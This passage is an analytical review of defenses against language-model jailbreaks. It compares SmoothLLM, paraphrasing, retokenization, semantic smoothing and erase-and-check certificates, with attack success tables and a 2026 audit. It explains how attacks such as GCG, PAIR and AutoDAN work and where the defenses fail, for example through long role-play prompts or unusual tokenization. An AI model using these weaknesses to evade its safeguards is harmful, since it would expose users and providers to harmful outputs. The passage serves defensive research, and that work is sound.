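PIQA is the only one of the three on which Llama 2 did well to begin with, so it is the best guide to SmoothLLM's effect on accuracy. At q = 5%, the smallest drop is from 76.7% to 70.3%, with patches and 20 copies. With ten copies and swaps, the kind of change behind the strongest GCG results, accuracy drops to 62.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model loses more than half of its advantage over guessing. On OpenBookQA, the same setting lowers accuracy to the level of guessing or slightly below. Patches do less harm, probably because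 they confine the damage to one part of the question.

Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA also falls, from 77.4% to 66.1% with ten copies and swaps at q = 5%. These tests stop at 5%, but the two-copy result against GCG used 10%, so the loss of accuracy at that setting is unknown. Accuracy would presumably be lower still, since scores on PIQA and OpenBookQA fell as q rose at every number of copies tested.

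Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how much typos would harm a chatbot's answers, because the questions are short and one wrong character in an answer option can change which option is correct. Typos would do less harm to a request for help with a long letter. But code, numbers and names are hard to repair after a typo because they are hard to predict from their context.

### Answering the original prompt

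In the June 2024 version, Robey and colleagues include a variant called TiltedSmoothLLM, meant to avoid most of this loss. It uses the altered copies only for the vote. If the vote comes out safe, the model answers the original prompt. On JBB-Behaviors, the variant held up about as well as the standard form. PAIR's success rate was 43% on Vicuna, 10% on GPT-3.5 and 25% on GPT-4, while GCG's never exceeded 2%. Those figures don't measure the quality of ordinary answers, but a harmless prompt that reaches the model unaltered should get its usual answer.

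As written, however, the rule would let a GCG attack succeed. When random changes disable the GCG suffix, the model refuses the copies, so the vote is safe, and the model then receives the original prompt with its suffix intact. GCG's reported success rate against the variant on Vicuna is 0%, so the program the team tested can't have worked that way.

The variant raises the share of answers that must count as jailbreaks from more than half to more than nine tenths, which with ten copies means all ten. Under the phrase-matching judge, ten apparent jailbreaks mean that the model refused none of the copies. The threshold suggests that the program instead answers the original prompt only in that case and treats a single refusal as a sign of an attack. That would be a sensible defense, but it would also make the system more likely to refuse a harmless prompt if one garbled copy happened to draw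 a refusal.

### How the claims changed

The first version of the paper, from October 2023, predated PAIR and targeted GCG. An early revision, written while the paper was under review at ICLR 2024, added a test on PAIR. Robey and colleagues wrote in that revision that they had not designed SmoothLLM for such attacks, but reported that swaps cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 92% to around 50%. They called this the first and only demonstration of a defense against attacks like PAIR.

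Robey and colleagues included none of that in the abstract that accompanied the paper at a NeurIPS 2023 event. There they presented SmoothLLM as "the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaking attacks" and claimed attack success rates "below one percentage point" on numerous popular models, without saying that the figure referred to GCG. Someone who read only the abstract could easily have concluded that SmoothLLM stopped jailbreaks in general, when about half of the fluent ones tested in the early revision still worked.

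By June 2024 the abstract named the attacks, claiming that SmoothLLM "sets the state-of-the-art" against GCG, PAIR, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG. Of the four, only PAIR produces prompts written entirely in ordinary prose. RandomSearch combines a hand-written template with an optimized string, and AmpleGCG is a model trained to produce suffixes like GCG's.

In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Robey and colleagues replaced that claim with "offers improved robustness" against the same four attacks, and changed "the first algorithm" to "an algorithm". The new wording fits the evidence better, since the perplexity filter had done just as well against GCG, and 47% of PAIR attacks on Vicuna still worked against SmoothLLM. They also dropped the claim that SmoothLLM "avoids unnecessary conservatism" and acknowledged a "small, though non-negligible" loss of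 ordinary performance. "Small" is fair for patches at a low setting, but it understates the loss of almost 15 points on PIQA with swaps.

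## Paraphrasing, retokenization and semantic smoothing

SmoothLLM's typos leave most prose readable, so many fluent jailbreaks survive them. Three other defenses change a prompt without garbling it. Paraphrasing changes the wording, retokenization changes how the text splits into tokens, and semantic smoothing combines several kinds of rewriting with SmoothLLM's vote. Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing, retokenization and the perplexity filter against the same GCG suffixes in a September 2023 paper.

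### Paraphrasing a gibberish suffix

A paraphrasing defense sends the prompt to a second language model to be reworded, and the protected model receives only the reworded version. The idea comes from image recognition, where some defenses encode a picture and rebuild it with a generative model, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes. Paraphrasing should preserve the meaning of a request in plain English, but it is unlikely to reproduce the exact tokens that a GCG suffix depends on.

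Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens. The table shows how often three models complied.

| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, paraphrased | Bare request, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing brings the attack success rate back to about what it is for the same request without the adversarial suffix. The paraphraser disables the suffix, and the model then responds as it normally would. The defense therefore looks excellent on Vicuna, which normally refuses, and nearly useless on Alpaca, which normally complies, even though paraphrasing disables the suffix about equally well in both cases. These success rates depend mostly on the safety training of the model behind the paraphraser.

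Alpaca's 88% is still a little below its 95% for bare requests. Jain and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 sometimes recognized a harmful request and returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase. An attacker therefore also has to get past the paraphraser's safety training. This benefit comes from having a better-trained model read the prompt, and a provider could get it more directly by asking that model whether the request is harmful.

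A paraphraser can turn an adversarial suffix into a readable instruction instead of dropping it. For *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and read the results. Vicuna dropped the suffix in only 17 and turned it into a readable instruction in the other 83, such as to use a certain tone or to format the answer as computer code. People who saw one of the model's answers and two such paraphrases matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the readable versions seem to capture part of what the suffix had conveyed to the model. Most of them no longer worked as attacks, though, which suggests that a suffix's effect depends mostly on its exact tokens and little on any meaning they carry.

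### Paraphrasing a fluent jailbreak

Paraphrasing can be expected to do little against fluent jailbreaks, because they rely on content that a faithful paraphrase preserves, such as a scene, a role or an argument. For example, "You are a retired sea captain telling your grandson about the storm" might become "Play an old sailor, long since retired from command, who describes the storm to his grandson." Most of the words change, but the captain, the grandson and the storm remain.

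Two papers from February 2024 provide a test of this. *SafeDecoding* (2024) proposes a defense that adjusts the first few tokens of the model's answer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, propose one that guesses the user's real request from the answer. Both include paraphrasing as a baseline for their own method to beat, and both replay prompts that attacks had found against undefended models. These are the success rates on Vicuna, where AutoDAN is the genetic search by Liu and colleagues:

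| Attack | *SafeDecoding*, no defense | *SafeDecoding*, paraphrased | Wang and colleagues, no defense | Wang and colleagues, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 20% | 92% | 16% |
| PAIR | 88% | 26% | 92% | 20% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 70% | 96% | 70% |

The two tests used different sizes of Vicuna and different judges, so their close agreement is reassuring. As expected, about three quarters of AutoDAN's successful prompts still worked after paraphrasing. The PAIR result was unexpected, because paraphrasing stopped at least 70% of its successful prompts, almost as large a share as for GCG.

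PAIR probably does poorly here, as it does against SmoothLLM, because many of its prompts only just work. AutoDAN starts from long handwritten jailbreaks, which repeatedly push the model in the same direction. Wang and colleagues also ran PAIR against Vicuna with the paraphraser already in place, so that PAIR could discard drafts that failed after rewording, and it then succeeded 96% of the time. Prompts that survive paraphrasing are evidently easy to find, and PAIR's poor results in the table reflect the particular prompts it happened to stop at.

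The success rates of other fluent attacks fell less. In the *SafeDecoding* tests, DeepInception, a fixed template that sets a request inside layers of fiction, succeeded 100% of the time on Vicuna with or without paraphrasing. For PAP, which presents requests with persuasive arguments, Wang and colleagues report a drop from 92% to 62% on GPT-3.5.

Paraphrasing seems to work better on models with stronger safety training. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it lowered AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 2 13B from 60% to 0% and PAIR's from 36% to 10%. A paraphrase usually weakens a fluent jailbreak somewhat, which is enough to make a model refuse if it was already close to refusing.

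The newest and most favorable result comes from *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments. It tested nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 AdvBench requests each. Paraphrasing reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 76% to 0% and PAIR's from 22% to 2%. The average across all nine attacks fell from 34% to 0.67%, or three successes in 450 attempts. Together with the Llama 2 results, this is strong evidence that paraphrasing can stop fluent jailbreaks in some systems.

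In the same experiments, paraphrasing made the model less useful on harmless prompts by an unusually large amount. Mia and colleagues tested it on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts. With paraphrasing, full or partial refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 8% to 33.2%, and a combined score for relevance, quality and helpfulness fell from 76% to 47%. XSTest is a severe test of overcaution, so a typical user would meet fewer refusals. But the score on harmless prompts fell by more than a third, so the paraphraser is probably losing much of their content. A jailbreak that loses its content also fails, which makes these experiments weaker evidence of what a faithful paraphrase would do.

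Paraphrasing can also help an attacker slightly. In the XSTest experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.5% of the plain harmful prompts before paraphrasing and 6.5% after. In the *SafeDecoding* tests, Vicuna's rate on bare AdvBench requests rose from 8% to 14%. A paraphraser may sometimes replace blunt wording with milder wording that the model is less likely to refuse. These increases also make it unlikely that the paraphraser in the 2026 experiment was simply refusing everything harmful.

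### Splitting words into smaller tokens

Retokenization splits a prompt into different tokens without changing its characters. Many language models tokenize text with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighboring pieces according to a fixed list of merges, until common words form one or two tokens. BPE-dropout randomly skips some of these merges, so the word "studying", normally a single token, might become "study" and "ing". A dropout rate of 0 gives the normal split, and a rate of 1 skips every merge, leaving single characters or bytes.

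Jain and colleagues suspected that GCG suffixes depended on particular combinations of tokens, so they hoped that retokenization would break the suffixes while doing little harm to ordinary text. Models can usually read a word that has been split into pieces, because misspellings and odd spacing split many words in their training data. The extra tokens do take up more of the model's context window.

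The best dropout rate for Vicuna and Guanaco was 0.4. The success rates in the table are averages over four runs, because the merges drop out at random.

| Model | GCG, normal tokens | GCG, 0.4 dropout | Bare request, normal tokens | Bare request, 0.4 dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

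About half of the attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco still worked after retokenization, so it is much weaker than paraphrasing against the attack Jain and colleagues chose it to counter. On Falcon, the attack did no better than a bare request even without the defense, so there was no added success for retokenization to remove.

Harmful requests without an adversarial suffix succeeded slightly more often on Vicuna and Guanaco when they were split into smaller tokens. Jain and colleagues checked by hand that the answers were coherent. They suggest that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokens, but that this refusal generalizes poorly to unusual ones. If so, developers could include requests split this way in safety training, though Jain and colleagues did not test this.

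*SafeDecoding* reports a much larger side effect on Vicuna, with success on bare AdvBench requests rising from 8% to 30%. These figures come from a phrase-matching judge, which tends to count too many successes. GPT-4 also rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and the average rose only from 1.34 to 1.58. If 30% of the answers had been fully harmful and the rest harmless, the average would have been 2.2. Many of the additional answers counted as successes were therefore probably confused or evasive.

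There is little reason to expect retokenization to stop a fluent jailbreak, because it leaves the words unchanged, and a model that can read a harmless prompt in broken tokens can read a jailbreak in them too. In the *SafeDecoding* tests on Vicuna, the success rates of PAIR and AutoDAN each fell only from 88% to 76%, and that of a set of handwritten jailbreak templates rose from 40% to 53%. The harm ratings again qualify these phrase-matching results, since AutoDAN's average fell from 4.92 to 2.62. Retokenization seems to have made many of Vicuna's answers to AutoDAN less useful to the attacker without making Vicuna refuse.

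### What ordinary users lose

Jain and colleagues measured how much the defenses degrade answers to harmless prompts using AlpacaEval's win rate, the share of a model's answers that an automated judge rates above those of an older OpenAI model. Paraphrasing lowered the win rate by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Retokenization at a rate of 0.4 lowered it from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco.

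Retokenization lowers the win rates by 6.8 and 4.3 percentage points, which is less than paraphrasing does if the paraphrasing figures are also in percentage points. Jain and colleagues don't specify whether they are. If those figures are shares of the original win rate, Vicuna loses about as much from retokenization (12%) as from paraphrasing (10%), and only Guanaco clearly does better with retokenization.

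Part of the loss from paraphrasing came from GPT-3.5 occasionally answering an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. A better paraphraser would make this mistake less often. Other losses are harder to avoid because some requests depend on exact wording. Someone who asks a chatbot to find the typos in a paragraph gets a useless answer if the paraphraser has already fixed them, and rewording may also corrupt code or a quotation. Jain and colleagues expected larger losses for prompts that contain worked examples. Their 100-token limit would also rule out any prompt containing a long document.

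*SafeDecoding* reports that paraphrasing also lowered scores on MT-Bench, which rates answers out of 10, from 6.70 to 5.76 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 5.52 for Llama 2. Paraphrasing about doubled the average time per token, while retokenization added 3% to 4%.

Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a perplexity filter has flagged, which would leave most harmless prompts unchanged. But a perplexity filter doesn't flag fluent jailbreaks, so they would also reach the model without being paraphrased, and any protection paraphrasing offers against them would be lost.

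### Semantic smoothing

Ji and colleagues published semantic smoothing in early 2024 as a defense against both gibberish and fluent attacks. Like SmoothLLM, it alters copies of each prompt and takes a vote over the responses, but it rewords the copies instead of adding random typos. It uses ten copies per prompt.

The protected model makes the copies itself, in one of seven ways. It can correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate the prompt into French, summarize it, paraphrase it or reformat it under headings. The first three make small changes that suit harmless prompts. Summarizing makes a large change, and Ji and colleagues consider it the best defense against a fluent jailbreak because it can remove the fictional setting and leave the request. A summary has to omit something, and an elaborate setting is an obvious candidate, whereas a faithful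 paraphrase would keep it.

No single kind of rewriting suits both attacks and harmless prompts, so a small trained network chooses among the seven kinds for each prompt. Its training rewarded choices that led the model to refuse attacks and to answer harmless prompts correctly. The training data included 50 attack prompts from GCG and 50 from PAIR.

The table shows some of the results on Vicuna-13B, using 50 AdvBench requests and attack prompts made for the undefended model. InstructionFollow measures how often answers obey precise instructions, such as writing entirely in lower case. Higher is better in the last two columns.

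| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | InstructionFollow | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% | 72.2% |
| Ten paraphrases and a vote | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
| Ten summaries and a vote | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Ten rewrites chosen by the network, and a vote | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

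Compared with SmoothLLM, the full method more than halves the success rates of both fluent attacks and recovers nearly all of the lost answer quality. However, a fifth of the PAIR prompts and a quarter of the AutoDAN prompts still succeed.

The vote appears to contribute little to this. Ten paraphrases with a vote did no better against PAIR and AutoDAN than a single paraphrase by GPT-3.5, although the comparison isn't exact because Vicuna wrote the ten. The improvement against fluent attacks comes mostly from summarizing, and the good scores on ordinary tasks come from not summarizing harmless prompts. The network favored summaries and reformatting for attack prompts, and spelling corrections and changes of tense for harmless ones.

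The network has therefore learned, at least roughly, to tell attacks from harmless prompts, and the defense depends on how well it does so. A jailbreak that looked harmless enough to receive only spelling corrections would be much more likely to succeed. When Ji and colleagues used spelling correction for all ten copies, 52% of PAIR prompts and 50% of AutoDAN prompts succeeded on Vicuna. Encouragingly, the network chose transformations well for AutoDAN prompts even though it had seen none in training. But AutoDAN and PAIR both rely heavily on invented scenes, so this is only a modest test of how the network would handle an unfamiliar style of attack.

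Attack results on the other two models were similar, but results on ordinary tasks were more mixed. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's success rate fell from 92% to 28% and AutoDAN's from 58% to 0%, while each quality measure dropped by two or three points. On Llama 2 7B, the success rates of GCG and AutoDAN fell to 0% and PAIR's fell from 86% to 24%, but the InstructionFollow score, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, dropped by almost a third, from 44.7% to 31.1%. Ji and colleagues describe performance on harmless prompts as often comparable to that of the undefended model, which is true of Vicuna and GPT-3.5 but not of Llama 2's instruction following.

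They also ran PAIR and AutoDAN directly against the defended models. On Vicuna with semantic smoothing, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time and AutoDAN 42%, compared with 76% and 90% on the undefended model. With SmoothLLM using swaps, the rates were 48% and 56%. Semantic smoothing kept its lead, but it stopped only a little over half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, compared with about three quarters or more of the ready-made prompts.

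Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the defense needs extra computation and relies heavily on the protected model's own abilities. With ten copies, every prompt requires ten rewrites, ten answers and ten judgements. A small model needs less compute for these thirty steps, but it may also rewrite prompts poorly. Llama 2's own poor rewriting may partly explain its losses on InstructionFollow.

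## Mathematical guarantees and the assumptions behind them

An experiment measures how well a defense works against the attacks tested. A mathematical guarantee, usually called a certificate, covers every attack that meets a stated condition, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Robey and colleagues derived a certificate for SmoothLLM. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed the erase-and-check defense to be certifiable. Both certificates assume that the attacker adds text to an ordinary harmful request, but many fluent jailbreaks don't do this.

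### The SmoothLLM certificate

SmoothLLM's certificate depends on how fragile the suffix is. A suffix is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. With a 5-unstable suffix, the attack still works after any four changes and fails after any five, regardless of where they are in the suffix.

Once k is given, the rest is counting. For swaps, the calculation uses these quantities:

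- m is the number of characters in the prompt, and s is the number in the suffix.
- M is the number of characters that SmoothLLM selects in each copy, which is q% of m, rounded down.
- v is the size of the alphabet from which the replacement characters come.
- N is the number of copies.
- C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Let α be the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack. Then

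α = Σ [C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)] × B(i),

where i runs from k to the smaller of M and s. The part in square brackets is the chance that exactly i of the M selected characters lie in the suffix. B(i) is the chance that at least k of those i characters really change, because a random replacement matches the original character once in v times:

B(i) = Σ C(i, j) × ((v − 1)/v)^j × (1/v)^(i − j),

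where j runs from k to i. The vote is safe if at least half of the copies defeat the attack. The chance of that is the defense success probability (DSP):

DSP = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t),

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N.

The June 2024 version of the paper has C(M, i) where it should have C(s, i). Taken literally, the misprinted formula makes α almost zero in the example below. Pratap and colleagues repeat the misprint in their 2026 audit.

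The example uses the average attack on Llama 2, a prompt of 168 characters with 96 in the suffix, and sets v = 100 and N = 10. At q = 5%, SmoothLLM selects 8 characters, of which 4.6 on average are in the suffix. At q = 10%, it selects 16.

| k | One copy, q = 5% | Vote, q = 5% | One copy, q = 10% | Vote, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
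| 8 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If k is larger than M, no copy can contain enough changes and the formula gives 0. Near that limit, the guarantee falls quickly. At q = 5%, it drops from near certainty to almost nothing as k goes from 2 to 8. Small differences in suffix length also matter. The June 2024 version gives the average suffix as 95 characters, which lowers the 0.66 in the table to 0.62.

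To use the table, a provider has to know k, which the certificate doesn't supply. k can differ from one suffix to the next, and the provider needs its value for a suffix that an attacker hasn't sent yet. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the attack is fragile and gives the probability that the random changes will break it. Randomized smoothing in image recognition doesn't need this assumption, because its guarantee follows from the vote across the copies.

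Robey and colleagues also derive a formula for patches, which overwrite one continuous block. With k = 5 and the same lengths, it gives a guarantee of 0.78 at q = 5% but only 0.84 at q = 10%, because about 40% of the possible blocks lie entirely or almost entirely in the request. If the prompt were ten times as long with the same suffix at the end, a patch at q = 5% would hit enough of the suffix only about 6% of the time, and the vote would almost never be safe. Swaps are spread over the whole prompt, so they would still change about five characters in the suffix. Patches did less damage to ordinary answers in the SmoothLLM tests, so a provider with long prompts would have to choose between accuracy and the guarantee.

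The derivation also assumes that typos in the request don't affect whether the model complies. It needs this assumption because SmoothLLM alters the request as well as the suffix, while k-unstable is defined for changes to the suffix alone. Typos in the request would usually weaken the attack, if anything, so the defense's true chance of success would be higher than the formula gives.

### Fluent jailbreaks and the k-unstable condition

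A role-play jailbreak has no separate suffix, so the formula has no value for s. If the whole prompt is counted as the suffix, every selected character falls inside it, and the result depends almost entirely on whether k is larger than M. For example, SmoothLLM at q = 5% selects 75 characters in a hypothetical 1,500-character role-play prompt. If the jailbreak still works with 75 characters changed, k is above 75 and the certificate gives a guarantee of 0.

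The theorem is still valid, but it isn't useful for such a prompt. It also doesn't explain SmoothLLM's partial success against PAIR, which probably depends on both which words the typos damage and how many typos there are, and a single number k can't describe both.

### Allowing some altered copies to succeed

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether real attacks have a sharp threshold. They changed more and more characters in GCG and PAIR attacks on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B and measured how often the attacks still worked. The success rate declined gradually, and they fitted it with the curve

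ASR(i) = a × e^(−b × i) + c,

where i is the number of changed characters, b sets how fast the rate falls, and c is the level at which it stops falling. They give these values for GCG on Llama 2. The last three columns follow from the curves.

| Kind of change | a | b | c | ASR, no changes | ASR, 5 changes | ASR, 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 0.2921 | 0.3756 | 0.0133 | 31% | 6% | 2% |
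| Patches | 0.1650 | 0.1121 | 0.0427 | 21% | 14% | 10% |

The two curves should agree when nothing is changed, because the suffix is then the same in both cases. They don't, so the fits are rough at that end. Kumarappan and Mehrotra give no values for PAIR, but report that its success rate generally falls more slowly and levels off higher.

They propose a weaker condition to match these curves. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the chance that the jailbreak still works is at most ε. The bound for one copy becomes

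α ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M),

with the same range for i as before. The formula for the vote doesn't change. Setting ε to 0 gives back the original certificate, except that the new bound leaves out B(i) and is therefore slightly too generous.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider an organization that accepts ε = 0.05 and wants SmoothLLM to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2. The fitted curve for swaps falls below 5% at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, the bound on α is about 0.93. They describe ten copies as typically sufficient, but their formula gives a guarantee above 99% with two.

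That result is too optimistic because ε is an average over many attacks, while the vote formula needs the value for the specific attack. If 5% of suffixes survive any number of changes and the other 95% fail after six, the average is 5%, as in the worked case. SmoothLLM would fail on that 5% of suffixes however many copies it made, but the formula gives a failure rate below one in ten thousand with ten copies. Estimating ε separately for each suffix and reporting how it varies would avoid this error.

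Averaging also weakens the evidence against the original condition. If every suffix had a sharp threshold, but at a different k, the average success rate would still decline smoothly. The level at which the curve flattens is better evidence, since a strictly k-unstable suffix should fail every time once enough characters are changed. For swaps that level is 1.3%, which a few mistakes by the judge could produce. The strict condition is implausible anyway, because some characters in a suffix surely matter more than others.

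The weaker condition suits fluent jailbreaks better because it allows ε to be large. If a jailbreak still works in 80% of altered copies, α can be as low as 0.2, and the guarantee with ten copies is about 3%. This describes the attack more realistically than a guarantee of exactly 0, but it offers no practical protection. Applying the condition to a PAIR prompt also requires deciding which part of the prompt counts as the suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted values may not carry over to other models and attacks, and that they tested only models with seven billion parameters.

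### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check needs no assumption about fragility. It uses a safety filter, a program that labels a text as harmful or harmless, and works like this when the attack is a suffix:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter labeled any version harmful.

If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the deletions removes exactly that suffix and leaves the original request. A filter that recognizes the request will then catch it, whatever the suffix says. For a harmful request P and added text A, Kumar and colleagues state the certificate as

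E[erase-and-check(P + A)] ≥ E[filter(P)] for every A of at most d tokens,

where each side is the expected share of harmful requests that the procedure or the filter catches.

The certificate covers both gibberish and fluent prose. A fluent 15-token sentence gives an attacker no advantage over a GCG suffix of the same length if the original request is left intact.

Kumar and colleagues only had to run the filter on plain harmful requests to find the guaranteed detection rate. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, detected 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the job, detected all 120 requests held back for testing. These are certified accuracies, meaning that no addition within the length limit can push detection of the same requests below these rates.

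The perfect score calls for some caution. The 120 harmful test requests and the 400 used for training and validation all came from AdvBench, which is repetitive. ChatGPT wrote the harmless examples in response to one repeated instruction. A filter could therefore do well partly by learning to tell the two sources apart. It might then miss a harmful request written in a different style, and erase-and-check would probably miss it too.

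The theorem doesn't limit false alarms, and each shortened version of a prompt that the filter checks is another chance for one. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, but "How do I kill" looks more harmful on its own. To reduce such errors, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts and told Llama 2 to label incomplete requests "not harmful". With up to 20 tokens deleted from the end, about 97% of harmless prompts passed the filter with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

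Erase-and-check, the defense in "Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting", blocks a prompt if any version looks harmful because this permits a stronger guarantee than a majority vote like SmoothLLM's. The paper proves that a majority vote over the same versions could cover suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, where d is the maximum number of tokens erased. With a longer suffix, too many of the versions would still contain part of it.

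### The cost of not knowing where the attack is

Deleting tokens from the end works only if the attack is at the end. To cover a block of text inserted anywhere, erase-and-check has to try every continuous stretch of up to d tokens. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the request, it has to try every possible set of up to d tokens. The number of checks rises steeply. For an invented prompt of 40 tokens with d = 20:

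| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

Kumar and colleagues tested scattered deletions of up to six tokens with DistilBERT. This took 28 seconds per prompt on a GPU. Their harmless prompts averaged only about 14 tokens.

The paper also proposes three faster versions that check only some of the deletions and therefore lose the guarantee. Its tests used a version of GCG adapted to fool the DistilBERT filter. With 20-token suffixes and no deletions, the filter missed every attack. Checking a random 30% of the deletions raised detection to above 90%.

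Kumar and colleagues place the AutoDAN attacks among those that add a suffix or an inserted block. The guarantee covers such an attack only if d is at least the length of the added text. Their tests stop at 30 tokens, while a role-play jailbreak can run to several hundred. If 300 tokens of role-play came before an intact 30-token request, erase-and-check would need about 54,000 checks to cover the insertion, and many more if the story continued after the request. Any one of those checks could also trigger a false alarm on a harmless prompt of the same length.

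More computation doesn't help if the attacker rewrites the request. A jailbreak may spread its harmful aim over a plot, a character's job and a closing question, so that no deletion recovers the original request. The filter might still recognize the whole prompt as harmful, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will. Kumar and colleagues leave guarantees for altered requests to future work.

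### An audit of the assumptions

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit that tests such assumptions on fluent jailbreaks. For each of six defenses, they wrote down the condition it relies on and, before looking at the data, predicted what the results would look like if that condition failed. One of the six, the perplexity filter, flagged none of their 100 jailbreaks.

SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% of characters swapped. Erase-and-check deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end, and semantic smoothing used seven reworded copies. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies. The sixth defense, a sequential monitor, watches whole conversations, so they tested it separately. These are the success rates of the single-prompt attacks, in percent:

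| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
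| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 11.5 |

No defense lowered the average by as much as three percentage points. But four of the six models refused every jailbreak without any defense, so only Phi-4 and Granite could show an improvement. The averages therefore understate the effect a defense could have on a vulnerable model, and the main evidence comes from 80 successful attacks on two models.

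Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defenses can make models less safe. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense, attacks succeeded more often than with no defense. Five of these cases involve erase-and-check or the perplexity filter, which are designed to block a prompt or pass it on unchanged. Neither can make a jailbreak work better, so these increases, including the 11-point one on DeepSeek, must come from random variation or some other difference between the runs.

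That casts doubt on the result they emphasize most, SmoothLLM's 14-point increase on Phi-4. They calculate a p-value of about 0.03 but did not adjust it for the 30 comparisons they made, one or two of which would be expected to reach that level by chance. They plausibly suggest that typos disturb the wording the model learned to refuse without changing the meaning. Jain and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for requests split into unusual tokens. Repeating the run with and without SmoothLLM would be a simple way to check the increase.

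Even so, the SmoothLLM results fit the prediction that the vote would make little difference. The jailbreaks averaged about 400 tokens, so swapping 10% of the characters made well over a hundred changes per copy. Across Phi-4 and Granite, 87 attacks succeeded with SmoothLLM and 80 without it. However, Pratap and colleagues did not test the k-unstable condition directly by counting how many individual copies still worked.

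For erase-and-check, the average success rate was 13.16% at all three depths, although the deepest deletion removed about 200 tokens. In each of 1,800 records, the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe. This would be expected if the harmful content runs through the whole prompt and no deletion isolates it. All versions were unsafe in 283 records, but Pratap and colleagues count 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defense missed, which is hard to explain. If "unsafe" was the filter's label, erase-and-check should have blocked all 283, since one harmful version is enough to block a prompt.

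Semantic smoothing did worse here than in the tests by Ji and colleagues, where it stopped most PAIR and AutoDAN prompts. The audit's configuration lists seven reworded copies but not the trained network that chooses among rewrites, and summaries had provided most of the protection against fluent attacks in the earlier tests. The audit also used different prompts, many of which people had written and shared online. The increases on Phi-4 and Granite are small enough to be due to chance.

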